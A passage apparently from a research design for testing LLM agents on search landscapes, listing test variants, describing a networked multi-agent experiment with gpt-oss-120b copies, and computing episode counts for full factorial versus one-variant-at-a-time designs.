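| Coupled searchers (NKC) | Sixteen networked agents searching one landscape | Agents whose moves change each other's scores |
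| Paid checks of the true objective | None | The whole variant |
| Separate contributions or comments | None | The whole variant |

The networked agents in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* were separate copies of gpt-oss-120b, each connected to three others, and the experimenters varied the shape of the network. This tests how agents use one another's discoveries, which a coupled landscape would also involve.

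Running every combination of the seven variants would take 128 versions of the test. At 80 episodes per version, the sample size calculated for the open-table test, each agent would run 10,240 episodes. Adding one variant at a time to the standard test would take eight versions and 640 episodes per agent, but would miss effects that depend on how variants combine. For example, misleading names may do little harm when the agent can see each contribution separately, but a great deal when it sees only a total.
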